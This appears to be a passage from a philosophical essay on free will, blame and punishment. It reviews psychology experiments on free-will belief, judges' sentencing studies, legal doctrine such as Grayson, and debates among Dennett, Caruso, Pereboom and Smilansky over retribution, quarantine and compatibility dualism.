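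In reply, *Motivated free will belief* (Clark, Winegard and Shariff, 2019) reported 14 new studies with 4,014 participants. In eight of them, participants rated the immoral behaviour as no more abnormal than the behaviour in the comparison group, but the immoral behaviour still increased attributions of free will and belief in free will. When the researchers pooled the existing experiments, immorality had an average correlation of 0.25 with judgements of the particular wrongdoer's freedom and 0.13 with belief in free will generally. In the published version, *Motivated Free Will Belief* (2021), they concede that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

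The smaller effect would be more revealing, because a theft may be evidence about the thief but not about whether everyone else has free will. If reading about a theft strengthens people's belief in human freedom, a wish to blame is a plausible reason. But with a correlation of 0.13, the stories accounted for less than 2 per cent of the differences in belief between participants, so this wish can't be the main reason people believe in free will.

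### Irrelevant changes to the question

In *Forget the Folk*, Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019) used the same idea to explain why surveys about compatibilism disagree. They suspected that people call free will compatible with determinism when they need to in order to keep blaming wrongdoers. If so, people's answers should change with details that are irrelevant to whether the two are compatible. They tested this in seven studies.

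In the first study, 106 students read that people have free will and can deserve praise and blame. Half then read an argument that human behaviour is determined, and the other half read an argument that it isn't. All the students then answered whether, if people have free will, all human behaviour could be the inevitable result of earlier causes. Of those who had read the argument for determinism, 44 per cent said yes, compared with 21 per cent of those who had read the argument against it. Clark and colleagues think that determinism seemed more threatening to students who had just considered that it might be true. However, the other group had just read that behaviour is not always inevitable, and some of them may have repeated this.

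In the second study, 370 students were asked to assume that scientists had shown either that human choices are determined or that they are not. Some then said whether it made sense to hold people responsible in general, while others answered about a man who had murdered his wife or one who had given 90 per cent of his salary to a children's cancer centre. The table shows how many said yes.

| | People in general | The murderer | The donor |
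|---|---|---|---|
| Choices determined | 34% | 42% | 55% |
| Choices not determined | 71% | 86% | 79% |

People again attributed responsibility more often in concrete cases than in answer to the abstract question. Clark and colleagues had expected this difference mainly when choices were determined, but it was about as large when they weren't. The murder case also mostly reduced the number of people who said they didn't know, rather than the number who said no.

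The next experiment was a purer test because it changed only the order of two arguments. The order should not matter, since if free will is compatible with determinism, then determinism is compatible with free will. Yet when the arguments used a robbery as their example, 42 per cent of students said the two were compatible if they read about free will first, and 21 per cent if they read about determinism first. When the example was a man eating pasta, the order made no difference. Clark and colleagues had predicted the opposite effect for the robbery. Their theory about motives can explain either result after the fact, so this result gives it little support. When they repeated the robbery version with 192 students, the difference shrank to 27 against 21 per cent and was not statistically significant.

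In the repeat study, over 90 per cent of students said that their own belief in free will and responsibility had influenced their answer at least somewhat, even though the instructions had told them to consider only whether the arguments were logically compatible.

In a further study, Clark and colleagues tried to remove the motive by having 162 participants read that society can hold people responsible without free will, because punishment deters. They expected this to make participants less willing to say that free will is compatible with determinism. They report a small, non-significant change in this direction (p = 0.098), but the averages they print moved in the opposite direction, from 3.76 before the passage to 3.97 after it.

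The last two studies were about souls and animals rather than compatibilism. In one, 65 per cent of 101 people thought that immaterial souls could exist in a deterministic world, and those who believed in souls were more likely to think so. This needn't be a mistake, since a soul could be one of the causes of a person's actions. In the other, 201 people read about the mental abilities of apes and monkeys. One version of the text concluded that if these animals have free will, humans do too, and the other concluded that if these animals have free will, humans don't. Average belief in animal free will was 69 out of 100 after the first version and 57 after the second, while belief in human free will was 88 after both.

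Clark and colleagues see this as bias, but part of it is sound logic. Someone who is sure that people have free will, and who accepts that people wouldn't have it if apes did, *should* conclude that apes don't. Participants also thought the same facts about apes supported animal free will much better in the first version (70) than in the second (49), which is harder to defend.

Together, the seven studies give some evidence that people's answers about compatibilism are unstable, and weaker evidence that a wish to blame is the reason. Misunderstanding may account for much of the instability. Depending on the study, between 23 and 65 per cent of participants gave the wrong answer when asked whether people in the deterministic world could have acted differently, although some compatibilists would dispute the answer counted as correct.

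None of this bears directly on whether anyone is responsible. A mother may badly want her son to be innocent, and he may be innocent. But if she would be just as sure if he were guilty, her certainty is poor evidence of his innocence. Similarly, if people would feel certain that Ruth deserves blame whether or not she does, philosophers can't rely much on that certainty to defend the claim that people sometimes deserve blame. They would need a reason to think the feeling depends on something about Ruth, such as whether she could understand what she was doing.

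### From belief to cheating

In 2008 the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler asked some students to read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing that free will is an illusion, and others to read a passage from the same book that didn't mention free will. The first group cheated more on a test. In a second experiment, reading statements against free will had a similar effect. These results seemed to support the philosopher Saul Smilansky's warning that morality might suffer if people stopped believing in free will.

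Other researchers have had trouble repeating these results. A 2015 attempt found no effect on cheating. *Many Labs 5*, part of a project that repeated disputed replications with improved methods, tested whether the arguments against free will had been too hard to understand or the measure of belief too unreliable. With 621 participants, the difference in cheating was only 0.08 standard deviations, and the improved methods did not change the result. *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020) reports five more studies, with between 162 and 982 participants. They suggest that it is hard to weaken people's belief in free will reliably and that any link with cheating is doubtful.

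### From belief to punishment

A weaker belief in free will might also have better effects. Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Free Will and Punishment*, predicted that it would make people less inclined to punish in order to give wrongdoers what they deserve, but no less inclined to punish for the effects of punishment. In a survey of 244 Americans, stronger belief in free will was associated with more support for retributive punishment (a standardised coefficient of 0.24), but was unrelated to support for punishment that benefits society (−0.02).

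To test whether belief in free will affects punishment, the researchers gave 46 students either Crick's argument or the neutral passage, followed by a story about a man who had beaten someone to death. The man would first undergo a treatment that was almost certain to stop him reoffending, and both lawyers agreed that keeping him in prison afterwards would deter nobody else. Any further years the students recommended should therefore reflect what they thought he deserved. Those who had read Crick's argument recommended about five years on average, and the others about ten. On the study's seven-point scale of sentences, the difference was 0.82 standard deviations, which is large for a short text.

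In the next experiment, 88 students read popular articles about either the brain activity that precedes conscious intentions or unrelated science. Those who read about the brain blamed the man less (by 0.52 standard deviations) and recommended shorter sentences (by 0.45). The brain articles didn't mention free will and lowered belief in it only slightly (p = 0.07). Shariff and colleagues also found that support for retribution dropped among students who took a neuroscience course.

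These experiments were small, and the best overall evidence comes from a later review. *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, including Schooler, 2022) pooled 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The table gives the average effects, in standard deviations, of messages against free will. If the range includes zero, the result is not statistically significant.

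| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 |
| Belief in determinism | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.24 |
| Antisocial behaviour and attitudes | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
| Cheating | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 |
| Punishment | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 |

The messages change what people say they believe, but the evidence that they change behaviour comes mostly from small studies. Small studies need a large effect to reach statistical significance, and researchers are less likely to publish results that don't reach it. When Genschow and colleagues corrected for this, the estimated effects on antisocial behaviour, cheating and punishment all fell to zero. The corrections for cheating and punishment are unreliable because few experiments measured them, so a modest effect on sentencing is still possible.

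The experiments are also a poor test of what would happen if people gave up their belief in free will. A single text lowers the belief only a little, and the effect fades even during the experiment. The texts also reduce belief in a mind separate from the body at least as much as they reduce belief in free will, and they make people more inclined to believe in fate, which determinism doesn't imply.

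People who believe more strongly in free will tend to favour harsher punishment, and a 2017 analysis of survey data from 46 countries found the same pattern. The belief may also affect how people explain behaviour. In 2017, Genschow and colleagues reported that weakening it led people to attribute others' behaviour less to character and more to circumstances. According to FORRT's *Belief in free will affects causal attributions when judging others' behavior*, a 2024 replication succeeded. This makes an effect on blame more plausible, but attributing someone's behaviour more to circumstances does not necessarily mean blaming them less.

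That step may fail if, as Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) suggest, people don't consult their general belief in free will when they judge a wrongdoer. Ruth's employer wants to know whether *she* had a choice, and he may never consider an argument about humanity as a whole. The experiments on the wish to blame fit this suggestion fairly well, since wrongdoing affected judgments of the wrongdoer's freedom more than it affected belief in free will in general.

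### How judges respond

Judges' reactions matter more than students' because judges sentence people as part of their job. In *Professional judges' disbelief in free will does not decrease punishment*, Genschow, Rigoni and colleagues gave 87 German judges either Crick's argument or the neutral passage and asked them to recommend sentences for ten serious crimes. Judges who read the argument recommended an average of 110 months and the others 115, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.54).

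The study is less conclusive than its title suggests. The judges' overall score for belief in free will fell by 0.56 standard deviations, but this score also included their beliefs about determinism and about whether the mind is separate from the body. On the questions about free will itself, the two groups' averages hardly differed (3.89 and 3.98). Recommendations also varied so much among judges that the study could easily have missed a one-year reduction. The judges had spent much more of their careers on private law than on criminal law, where they averaged less than three years.

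In *The double-edged sword*, Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) gave 181 American state trial judges a hypothetical case, based on a real one, about a convicted man diagnosed with psychopathy. Some of them also read expert evidence about a biological cause of his condition. This evidence lowered the average sentence from 13.93 to 12.83 years and raised the proportion of judges who listed mitigating factors from 30 to 48 per cent, although 87 per cent of all the judges listed aggravating ones.

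The same explanation can count for and against an offender because judges have more than one reason to imprison people. If a disorder makes it harder for a man to feel concern for others or control himself, he may deserve less blame for his violence. But if the disorder is permanent, he is also more likely to be violent again, which is a reason to imprison him for longer. A judge who cared only about public safety might even give the man with psychopathy a longer sentence because of the biological evidence. One judge quoted by The Psychologist considered both blame and risk, and wrote that "these factors balance out". Shariff's students didn't face this conflict, since treatment had already made their offender safe.

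It is less clear why the evidence should reduce his blame at all, since judges in both groups knew about the diagnosis. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert objected that addiction also has a biological basis, as does antisocial personality disorder, which half of all prisoners have been diagnosed with. If a biological basis is enough for a shorter sentence, most prisoners might qualify. A better reason, which the judges may have had, is that the evidence made the man's incapacity more credible, as an X-ray can confirm that someone who limps has a broken bone. Ruth's greed presumably has a basis in her brain too, but it doesn't stop her from understanding why she should leave the money alone.

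## Punishment with and without desert

Punishment has several justifications, and only one of them depends on free will. A judge can therefore have one reason to shorten an offender's sentence and another to lengthen it.

Retributivism is the view that punishment is justified, at least partly, because the offender deserves it. A retributivist thinks Ruth should be punished even if she would never steal again and nobody else would ever hear about the theft. This view appeals to basic desert, so it fails if responsibility sceptics are right. The other main justifications depend on what punishment will achieve.

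| Reason for punishing Ruth | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Retribution: she deserves it | She had whatever control basic desert requires |
| Deterrence: it will discourage her and others from stealing | People take the threat of punishment into account |
| Incapacitation: she can't rob tills while she is in prison | She would probably steal again if she were free |
| Moral education: it will help her see why stealing is wrong | She can learn this, and punishment is a good way to teach it |

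The last three conditions could all hold in a deterministic world, and even in a world where nobody ever deserved anything.

If deterrence is all that matters, convicting an innocent cashier might work as well as convicting Ruth, provided nobody found out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three replies to this objection. Some consequentialists accept that the conviction would be right if it had the best results. Others say that we could never trust the state to pick out the rare cases where convicting an innocent person would have the best results, so the law should always forbid it. A third group thinks that criminal law has aims beyond reducing crime, and that these would protect the innocent. The second reply is sensible as policy, but most people think it would be wrong to frame the cashier even if officials never made mistakes.

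Punishment as moral education avoids this problem because it has to benefit the person punished. Jean Hampton argued in 1984 that punishment should lead wrongdoers to reject crime for moral reasons, not just to avoid pain. But Ruth already knows that stealing is wrong. Adults are also harder to change than children, and it is far from clear that prison improves them.

Many people therefore combine the justifications, saying that the purpose of punishment is to prevent crime but that nobody should suffer more than they deserve. This view still depends on free will, even though it uses desert only as an upper limit. If nobody deserves to suffer at all, the limit is zero, and a free will sceptic who accepted that limit would have to oppose all punishment.

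### What the law asks

Criminal courts excuse people on several grounds without hearing evidence about determinism. According to Open Casebook's *Culpability*, New York law defines a voluntary act as a bodily movement "performed consciously as a result of effort or determination", where "determination" means resolve. If Ruth had swept the notes into her bag during a seizure, she would not have acted voluntarily. But the definition also covers knowingly keeping something after having time to get rid of it, so she would not have this excuse if she later found the notes and kept them.

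Under the traditional English test for insanity, which dates from 1843, a defendant is insane if a disease of the mind prevented him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. Owen, the kleptomaniac, knew both. Some American states also excuse people who lack the capacity to obey the law, so he would have a better chance there.

A defendant who pleads duress, by contrast, admits that he knew what he was doing but says that a threat made him do it. Ted Grayson used this defence in the case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *United States v. Grayson* (1978). He had escaped from a federal prison camp in 1975, and the FBI caught him two days later. He said he had run away because another inmate had threatened him over a gambling debt, using a stick with a nail through it. Other evidence contradicted important parts of his story, and the jury convicted him.

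The trial judge had told the jury to consider whether "an ordinary man" would have felt it necessary to leave. Justice Stewart observed in his dissent that the jurors could have believed Grayson's whole story and still found him guilty. Jurors applying this test compare the defendant with other people and don't have to decide whether this particular man, with his past and temperament, could have stayed.

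These rules fit compatibilist theories fairly well, since they excuse people who did not choose to do wrong, could not understand what they were doing, or faced a threat that most people would give in to. Deterrence also explains part of the pattern, because the threat of punishment can't prevent a seizure. But punishing the insane might still deter sane people who hope to fake insanity, and most of us would think it unfair even if it did.

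### The remark in Grayson

The judge could have given Grayson up to five years. He gave him two, explaining that he wanted to deter Grayson and others, and had also taken into account that the defence was "a complete fabrication". The Supreme Court upheld the sentence by six votes to three. It reasoned that lying under oath is evidence of a defendant's attitude to society and his prospects for rehabilitation.

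Mains (1978), in *Constitutional Criminal Procedure*, describes an earlier decision in which an appeals court in Washington found that a lie in court is poor evidence that a defendant can't reform. The court reasoned that even defendants who sincerely regret their crimes may lie to stay out of prison. According to a passage from the writer Sam Harris on Quotewise, the Supreme Court objected that this argument relied partly on "a deterministic view of human conduct" that conflicts with the basic principles of criminal justice. Caruso, in his introduction to Caruso and Dennett's *Just Deserts* (2021), quotes more of the remark, in which the Court held that American law rests on a belief in free will and in the "ability and duty of the normal individual to choose between good and evil".

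Sceptics often read too much into this by citing it as proof that the legal system depends on the kind of free will they deny. The appeals court had said only that fear of prison makes people lie, which is true whether or not determinism is true. A compatibilist can also agree that normal people can choose between good and evil. And the Supreme Court itself treated a lie as a sign of how a man would behave later, which makes sense only if people's actions depend partly on lasting features of their character.

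The U.S. Supreme Court also described how the aims of American sentencing had changed. Early laws gave each crime a fixed penalty. Later, judges could choose within a range according to the harm done and the offender's culpability, but retribution was still the main purpose. About a century before *Grayson*, reformers began to argue for rehabilitation instead. The new aim was not always kinder to offenders. In *Williams v. New York* (1949), the jury had recommended life imprisonment, but the judge imposed the death penalty, partly because of a report describing other crimes for which no court had convicted the defendant. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence, saying that punishment should fit the offender and not merely the crime.

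Retribution has since regained prominence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the American Law Institute has made desert the dominant principle for sentencing in its Model Penal Code, which many states use as a guide. American courts still consider deterrence and danger, but an argument against basic desert would remove much of the official justification for their sentences.

### Schlick and the point of applying a motive

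Moritz Schlick, a leading philosopher of the Vienna Circle, thought that once we understand the purpose of punishment, we also understand responsibility. *Free Will: A Pseudo-Problem?* (Bonicalzi, 2024) sets out his argument, first published in 1930. Schlick thought it barbaric to repay pain with more pain. He saw punishment as a form of education that gives the offender a motive not to repeat the act and others a motive not to imitate it. For Schlick, asking who is responsible means asking whom we should punish, and the answer is "the one upon whom the motive must have acted" to prevent the crime.

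On Schlick's view, Ruth is responsible for the missing money because punishment could change her motives. Her upbringing may have made her greedy, but nobody can calculate its contribution or do anything about it now. If a robber forces her to open the till, society needs to change the robber's motives, not hers. Schlick thought we don't punish the mentally ill because threats and promises would not change their behaviour. He concluded that responsibility is compatible with causation and even requires it, since punishment could not influence a choice that had no causes.

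The Scottish philosopher C. A. Campbell replied in 1951 that punishment can also train animals, which nobody considers morally responsible. He also pointed out that people often blame an offender less because of a bad upbringing. If responsibility were only a matter of whether punishment would work, it is hard to see why a bad upbringing should count in the offender's favour, since he might even need more education than other people.

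Bonicalzi defends Schlick by saying that Schlick cares less about whether punishment would work than about where the causes of an act come together. This would explain how we can hold someone responsible after he has died. It helps less with animals, since the causes of a dog's theft also come together in the dog. Schlick gives a reasonable account of whom it is useful to punish, but when Ruth's employer says that the theft was her fault, he doesn't seem to mean that punishing her would improve her behavior.

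### Dennett's rules and Caruso's objection

Dennett agrees with Schlick that retribution does not justify punishment, but he wants to keep desert. In their book, he and Caruso debate whether he can. Dennett's first example is a promise. If you break a promise to me without an excuse, I blame you for what you did, not to improve your future behaviour. He thinks that people with normal self-control know that others will hold them to account in this way, and that they tacitly accept this in exchange for their political freedom. He concludes that they deserve a penalty when they break the law, unlike a madman whom the state locks up only for public safety.

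In his comparison with sport, a referee sends a player off because of the foul he committed, but the rule exists because the game would be worse without it. In a foreword to the book, Pereboom describes how a legal system could work the same way. Judges would consider only what an offender had done, while the system as a whole would be justified by the crimes it prevents. Offenders would deserve their sentences, but their desert would not be basic.

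Pereboom also describes a case, adapted from Kant, that separates the two kinds of desert. A man murders everyone else on a remote island. He is too full of hatred to reform, he can't escape, and nobody will ever visit. No society is left whose rules could benefit anyone. If you think he still deserves to suffer, you probably believe in basic desert. Caruso thinks this belief is widespread and should be the subject of the debate. Dennett doubts it is common and thinks the concept of desert would survive without it.

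Dennett's comparison with sport shows that people can deserve a penalty under a rule that exists for its benefits. It is less clear whether the comparison can justify prison. Footballers choose to play and can stop, but hardly anyone chooses which country's laws to live under. Players can also accept a rule that penalises accidental fouls, so a penalty under an accepted rule doesn't always imply blame. And if the law gave thieves ten years for taking two hundred pounds, the sentence would be unfair even if Ruth had known about it beforehand. Dennett can say that fair rules excuse people who can't follow them and avoid penalties that do more harm than good, but then the punishment is justified mainly by the fairness of the rules and very little by people's tacit acceptance of them.

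Caruso worries that the word "desert" will keep its retributive associations. Dennett answers that dropping it would obscure the difference between a culprit and someone who can't control himself. Pereboom finds the two close on the basic questions about free will. Caruso and Dennett both think American punishment needs serious reform, but they disagree about how to treat criminals, and Pereboom is not sure that their disagreement about desert explains this.

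Suppose Ruth stole money but has paid it back, is truly sorry and will never steal again. Dennett would still have a reason to punish her, because people could easily exploit a law that let off everyone who had become harmless. He could also say that she deserves the penalty. Caruso could not say that, so he would need some other reason for making her suffer to keep the threat of punishment credible.

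In *How to Live Well Without Free Will* (2026), Caruso asks how people who give up belief in free will could still have love and friendship and make good choices. Carroll (2026) introduces an interview about the book, *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will*, by saying that Caruso is not against enforcing the law but opposes the idea that wrongdoers deserve punishment, and that giving up this idea might change both why and how we enforce the law. Carroll, a physicist, found that he and Caruso disagreed mostly about terminology.

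### How certain a reason for severe harm must be

So far a retributivist could answer that nobody has shown that basic desert doesn't exist. Several sceptics, including Caruso and Benjamin Vilhauer, think that nobody needs to. Their epistemic argument concerns what we are entitled to do while the question is still open:

1. Legal punishment deliberately harms people, often severely.
2. To harm someone severely and deliberately, we need a justification that is beyond reasonable doubt.
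3. Retributivists justify the harm by saying that offenders had the free will that basic desert requires.
4. It is not beyond reasonable doubt that anybody has this kind of free will.
5. So retributivism does not justify severe punishment.

The second line of argument extends a principle that courts already apply. If a jury thought it only fairly likely that Ruth had taken the money, it would have to acquit her. The sceptic asks why we should accept a weaker case for the claim that people who do take money deserve to suffer.

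Retributivists can reply that the criminal standard of proof applies to what the defendant did, not to philosophical claims. Courts have never required proof beyond reasonable doubt that other people have minds or that murder is wrong. But hardly anyone seriously doubts those things, whereas informed people have disagreed about free will for centuries.

A better reply is that the second line would also rule out other justifications. Deterrence relies on disputed moral claims, and so does any theory that lets the state lock people up to protect others. Sceptics who use the epistemic argument have to show that their own alternative rests on something much more secure. They usually appeal to the right of self-defence, which people with very different views about free will accept. The basic right is less controversial than basic desert, though people disagree about how far it extends.

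The argument is also weaker when the harm is smaller. Ruth's employer doesn't need to be certain about free will before telling her that she has behaved badly, but he would need a very good reason to support sending her to prison for a year only to make her suffer.

### Quarantine

Pereboom and Caruso's alternative to retribution starts with infectious disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the comparison roughly as follows:

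1. No criminal is morally responsible in the sense that involves basic desert.
2. Many carriers of dangerous diseases are not responsible for being infected either.
3. We may nevertheless quarantine some of them, because people have a right to protect themselves and others.
4. For similar reasons, we may detain a dangerous criminal even though he does not deserve it.

Pereboom and Caruso rely on this right rather than on the total benefits of detention because they want to avoid the objection that consequentialists would use people merely as means. The right allows the state to lock up someone who threatens others, but not to convict an innocent cashier as an example, since she threatens nobody.

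The right also has limits. We may not treat a carrier more harshly than we need to to stop the infection spreading. Similarly, someone who has committed a minor crime might need only monitoring. We should try to cure the people we quarantine, and likewise try to rehabilitate offenders and look after their well-being. Someone who can't change and remains very dangerous might have to stay locked up indefinitely, but we may not make his life more miserable than safety requires. Caruso adds that, just as public health services try to prevent epidemics, governments should deal with the causes of crime through measures such as better education and mental health care.

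A retributivist would ask how serious Ruth's theft was and how much she was to blame, and might recommend a fine or a short sentence. A court following the quarantine model would instead ask how likely she is to steal again. It might make her repay the money and keep her away from tills for a while. If she is no longer a threat, it would have no reason to detain her.

Owen is less blameworthy than Ruth but much more likely to steal again, so the quarantine model may allow more restrictions on him than on her. This will seem unfair to anyone who thinks restrictions should depend on how blameworthy someone is. Pereboom and Caruso would say that the restrictions are not a judgment on him, and that he has a claim to treatment.

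Suppose Colin has attacked three strangers with a knife, killing one of them, and says he will do it again. A retributivist might sentence him to twenty years in prison. If he is just as dangerous at the end of his sentence, retributivism alone provides no reason to keep him there. If treatment makes him safe after two years, retributivism requires him to serve the other eighteen, while the quarantine model requires his release.

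### Funishment

In a 2011 article Saul Smilansky argued that sceptics can't stop at making detention no harsher than necessary. If Colin doesn't deserve to lose his freedom, he is making a large sacrifice for everyone else's safety, and fairness seems to require compensation. His prison should therefore be as pleasant as possible, perhaps like an expensive hotel that he can't leave. Smilansky called this "funishment". It would be very costly for each person detained, and it would no longer deter many people from crime, so there would be more victims and more people to detain. He concluded that the sceptic's principles would be self-defeating in practice.

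Sceptics can reply that the comparison with quarantine doesn't support hotels. We owe people in quarantine decent conditions and medical care, but not luxury. Most people would also hate to lose their freedom, even in comfortable surroundings, so detention would still deter them. Potential victims have claims too, and if luxurious prisons would lead to more stabbings, Colin can't demand luxury merely because he doesn't deserve to be detained.

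This is enough to reject the hotel, but Smilansky is right that the state owes detainees something. Many people think that during an epidemic the state should at least replace the wages of those it orders to stay at home. A sceptic should probably accept that detainees are entitled to much better conditions than most prisons provide. The appeal to potential victims also has a problem. If the state keeps Colin in worse conditions than it could afford to provide, because this will discourage *other* people from stabbing anyone, it is making him suffer for the effect on strangers. The right of self-defence was supposed to rule that out.

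### People who have done nothing

We can quarantine carriers of a disease who have done nothing wrong. So if danger justifies detention, it seems that the state could lock up people who have committed no crime but probably will, since someone can be innocent so far and still be dangerous.

Defenders of quarantine usually answer that we can't predict crime well enough, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose that 100 out of a million adults will stab someone next year, and that a test identifies 99 of them but also wrongly identifies 1 per cent of everybody else. The test would then wrongly identify 9,999 people, and fewer than one in a hundred of those it identified would stab anyone. Colin is different because his past attacks are much better evidence than a positive result on such a test. A government that tested everyone would also intrude on their privacy and could easily abuse its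 power.

These are good reasons to oppose any scheme likely to exist, but they depend on tests being imperfect and governments being untrustworthy. Many people think imprisoning someone for a future crime would be wrong even if the prediction were very reliable. Smilansky (2025) explains why in *Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism*. Respecting people partly means treating them according to what they choose to do, and taking great care not to punish anyone who lacked control over their actions. Someone who has not yet attacked anybody can still decide not to.

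A sceptic can accept much of this without basic desert, since people have a strong interest in being able to avoid prison by obeying the law. But most countries make exceptions, detaining some people whose mental illness makes them dangerous even if they have committed no crime, and few retributivists object. So retributivists also need a rule about when danger alone justifies detention. They can say that such detention isn't punishment, but that wouldn't make much difference to the person detained.

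Similar worries apply to release. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Grayson* quotes an 1899 article arguing that convicts, whatever their crimes, should stay in prison until they showed they were fit to live in a free community. No American jurisdiction adopted this idea in full, partly because people worried about personal liberty and doubted that officials could tell who had reformed. The quarantine model needs safeguards against the same danger, such as regular reviews in which the state must prove that someone is still a threat.

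### Proportionality

Retributivists also object that, without desert, nothing keeps a sentence in proportion to the crime. If Owen can never stop stealing, the quarantine model might seem to allow the state to hold him for life.

Pereboom and Caruso can answer that self-defence has its own limits. You may not shoot someone to stop him taking your umbrella, even if he will otherwise take one every week. Likewise, the harm Owen threatens is too small to justify decades in prison, however certain it is. Retributivists also have trouble setting exact amounts of punishment. They can say with some confidence that Colin deserves more than Ruth, but they have no agreed way to decide whether Ruth deserves a fine or a month in prison.

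The reply works less well for serious crimes that are unlikely to happen again. Suppose a man murders his uncle for an inheritance, and there is good evidence that he will never hurt anyone else. The quarantine model seems to provide no reason to detain him. Most people would find this outrageous. Shariff's students wanted a killer to spend years in prison even after treatment had made him safe.

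A sceptic can say that this outrage is just the belief in basic desert, which is what the argument is about. But people who aren't retributivists should worry too, because seeing the murderer go free might encourage others to kill for an inheritance. Pereboom has since allowed some penalties, such as fines and short prison sentences, to deter others. That would deal with Ruth fairly well, but a short sentence may not be enough to deter someone from killing for a fortune. If it isn't, sceptics have to choose between accepting more murders and imprisoning a harmless man for years as a warning to others, although they believe he doesn't deserve it.

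## Theories that accept the conflict or revise the concept

Sceptics struggle to explain why a murderer who is no longer dangerous should stay in prison, while their opponents struggle with why Robert Harris's childhood shouldn't count in his favour. Some philosophers have stopped looking for one account that fits everyone's intuitions about both kinds of case. Some of them think each side is partly right, others think the concept of responsibility needs changing, and others think we know people have free will without understanding how they could have it.

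### Compatibility dualism

Saul Smilansky has argued since 1993 that we should be partly compatibilists and partly sceptics. In his 2025 restatement, he assumes that nobody has libertarian free will. He thinks the control people do have is enough for responsibility for some purposes but not for others.

Suppose a man is choosing between schnitzel and spaghetti for lunch. He will get whichever he prefers, and he would give up the schnitzel if he learned of an excellent reason to avoid it. It is hard to see what further freedom he could want, even if the past and the laws of nature settled what he would prefer. This ordinary kind of control can matter a great deal. A woman who feels compelled to wash her hands dozens of times an hour would be much freer after successful therapy, even if the therapy worked deterministically. Such control also matters for blame, since it would be monstrous to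 punish a baby for waking his parents because he wants milk, but not to tell off a 17-year-old who did the same.

Suppose a man is serving many years in prison for a serious crime. He is a competent adult who committed it on purpose, after thinking about it, and he has no excuse that a court or a compatibilist would accept. He is losing the best years of his life in horrible surroundings and may never be happy again. Smilansky agrees that this is very different from framing an innocent man. But the prisoner's choice came from the way he was formed, and he had no opportunity to be formed differently. Smilansky calls such a life an "unfolding of the given" and thinks there is a real injustice in ruining it. He thinks compatibilists are right about the control people have but shallow about what its limits mean.

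He concludes that we should keep holding each other responsible, because respecting people involves taking their choices seriously, but judge them less harshly. Ruth would still deserve blame for the theft, but a court should be reluctant to ruin her life over it.

On Smilansky's view, "deserve" and "up to" in the five claims each have a modest sense and a demanding one. In the modest sense, people sometimes deserve blame and the transfer principle (claim 3) is false, while in the demanding sense the principle is true and nobody deserves blame. So he never has to accept all five claims in the same sense. A compatibilist or a sceptic could agree with this, but Smilansky is a dualist because he thinks both senses matter morally.

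### Whether dualism is coherent

An early review by Timothy O'Connor called this position "double-think", and calling one punishment both just and unjust does sound contradictory. Smilansky answers that compatibilists and sceptics largely agree about the facts. Both accept that the man would have eaten spaghetti if he had preferred it, and that he would choose schnitzel again if everything were exactly the same. They disagree about how much control responsibility requires. Smilansky compares this to setting a bar at different heights, and most adults clear the low bar but not the high one. He thinks philosophers miss this because they assume that only one side can be right, so any concession seems to risk giving up their whole position.

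Distinguishing two standards answers the charge of contradiction, since a swimmer can be fast enough for the school team and too slow for the Olympics. But the distinction doesn't show that both standards are correct. Two people can agree on every fact about a tax and disagree about whether it is fair, and one of them may be wrong. Smilansky therefore needs a reason to take the demanding standard seriously, especially as he thinks nobody could ever meet it.

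Lenman (2002), in *On the Alleged Shallowness of Compatibilism*, presses this point against Smilansky's earlier book, *Free Will and Illusion*. The argument is roughly this:

1. Necessarily, people deserve punishment in the demanding sense only if they have libertarian free will.
2. The idea of libertarian free will is incoherent, as Smilansky accepts.
3. So the idea of deserving punishment in the demanding sense is incoherent too.

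Lenman thinks nothing incoherent can be deep or worth wanting, so compatibilists lose nothing by doing without libertarian free will. Smilansky had argued that we can care about something even if it depends on an impossible condition. Lenman considers a mathematician who discovers that his life's project was incoherent. The mathematician can sensibly wish he hadn't wasted his career, because a worthwhile career is possible without that project. But the demanding kind of justice is impossible without libertarian free will.

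The argument makes it hard to regret the absence of libertarian freedom, but it is less convincing in the prisoner's case. His suffering is real, and if nothing could possibly make it fully just, one can coherently say that it is not fully just. Lenman replies that justice consists of the best principles people can find for living together. Such principles would allow punishment to protect people, and would let people avoid punishment by choosing well. On this view, punishing the prisoner under these principles is tragic but not unjust.

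Whether the prisoner's situation is "tragic" or "unjust" affects what we owe him. If he suffers an injustice, he has a claim against everyone else, perhaps to a shorter sentence or to the kind of compensation that Smilansky's "funishment" would provide. If his situation is only tragic, we have reason to pity him and treat him humanely, but we may owe him nothing more.

Even if dualism is coherent, it gives judges little guidance. Suppose a compatibilist would send the man to prison for twelve years. Smilansky's view suggests that the sentence should be shorter, but not by how much. He accepts that people who follow his view will often be uncertain and dissatisfied, and he suspects that a dislike of complexity is one reason so few philosophers have adopted it.

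### Leaving the illusion in place

Smilansky also makes a separate claim, illusionism, which a dualist could reject. He thinks most people wrongly believe they have libertarian free will, and that it is better if they go on believing it. Rähme (2013), in *Common Sense, Strict Incompatibilism, and Free Will*, quotes his remark that humanity is "fortunately deceived on the free will issue".

Smilansky fears that people who gave up the belief would have an excuse ready before they did anything wrong, and would see less value in their own efforts. He imagines one world where courts punish only the guilty and another where they punish only the innocent. By the demanding standard, nobody deserves punishment in either world, so that standard gives no reason to prefer one to the other. He worries that people who dwelt on this would take the difference less seriously. Lenman replies that if one standard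 is neutral and the other strongly favours the first world, the first world is clearly better overall. In the same way, someone with a fortune in a Swiss bank account is rich even if his Cayman Islands account is empty.

That settles which world is better, but not how people would behave. The experiments on cheating give little support to Smilansky's fear, though they weakened people's belief in free will only slightly.

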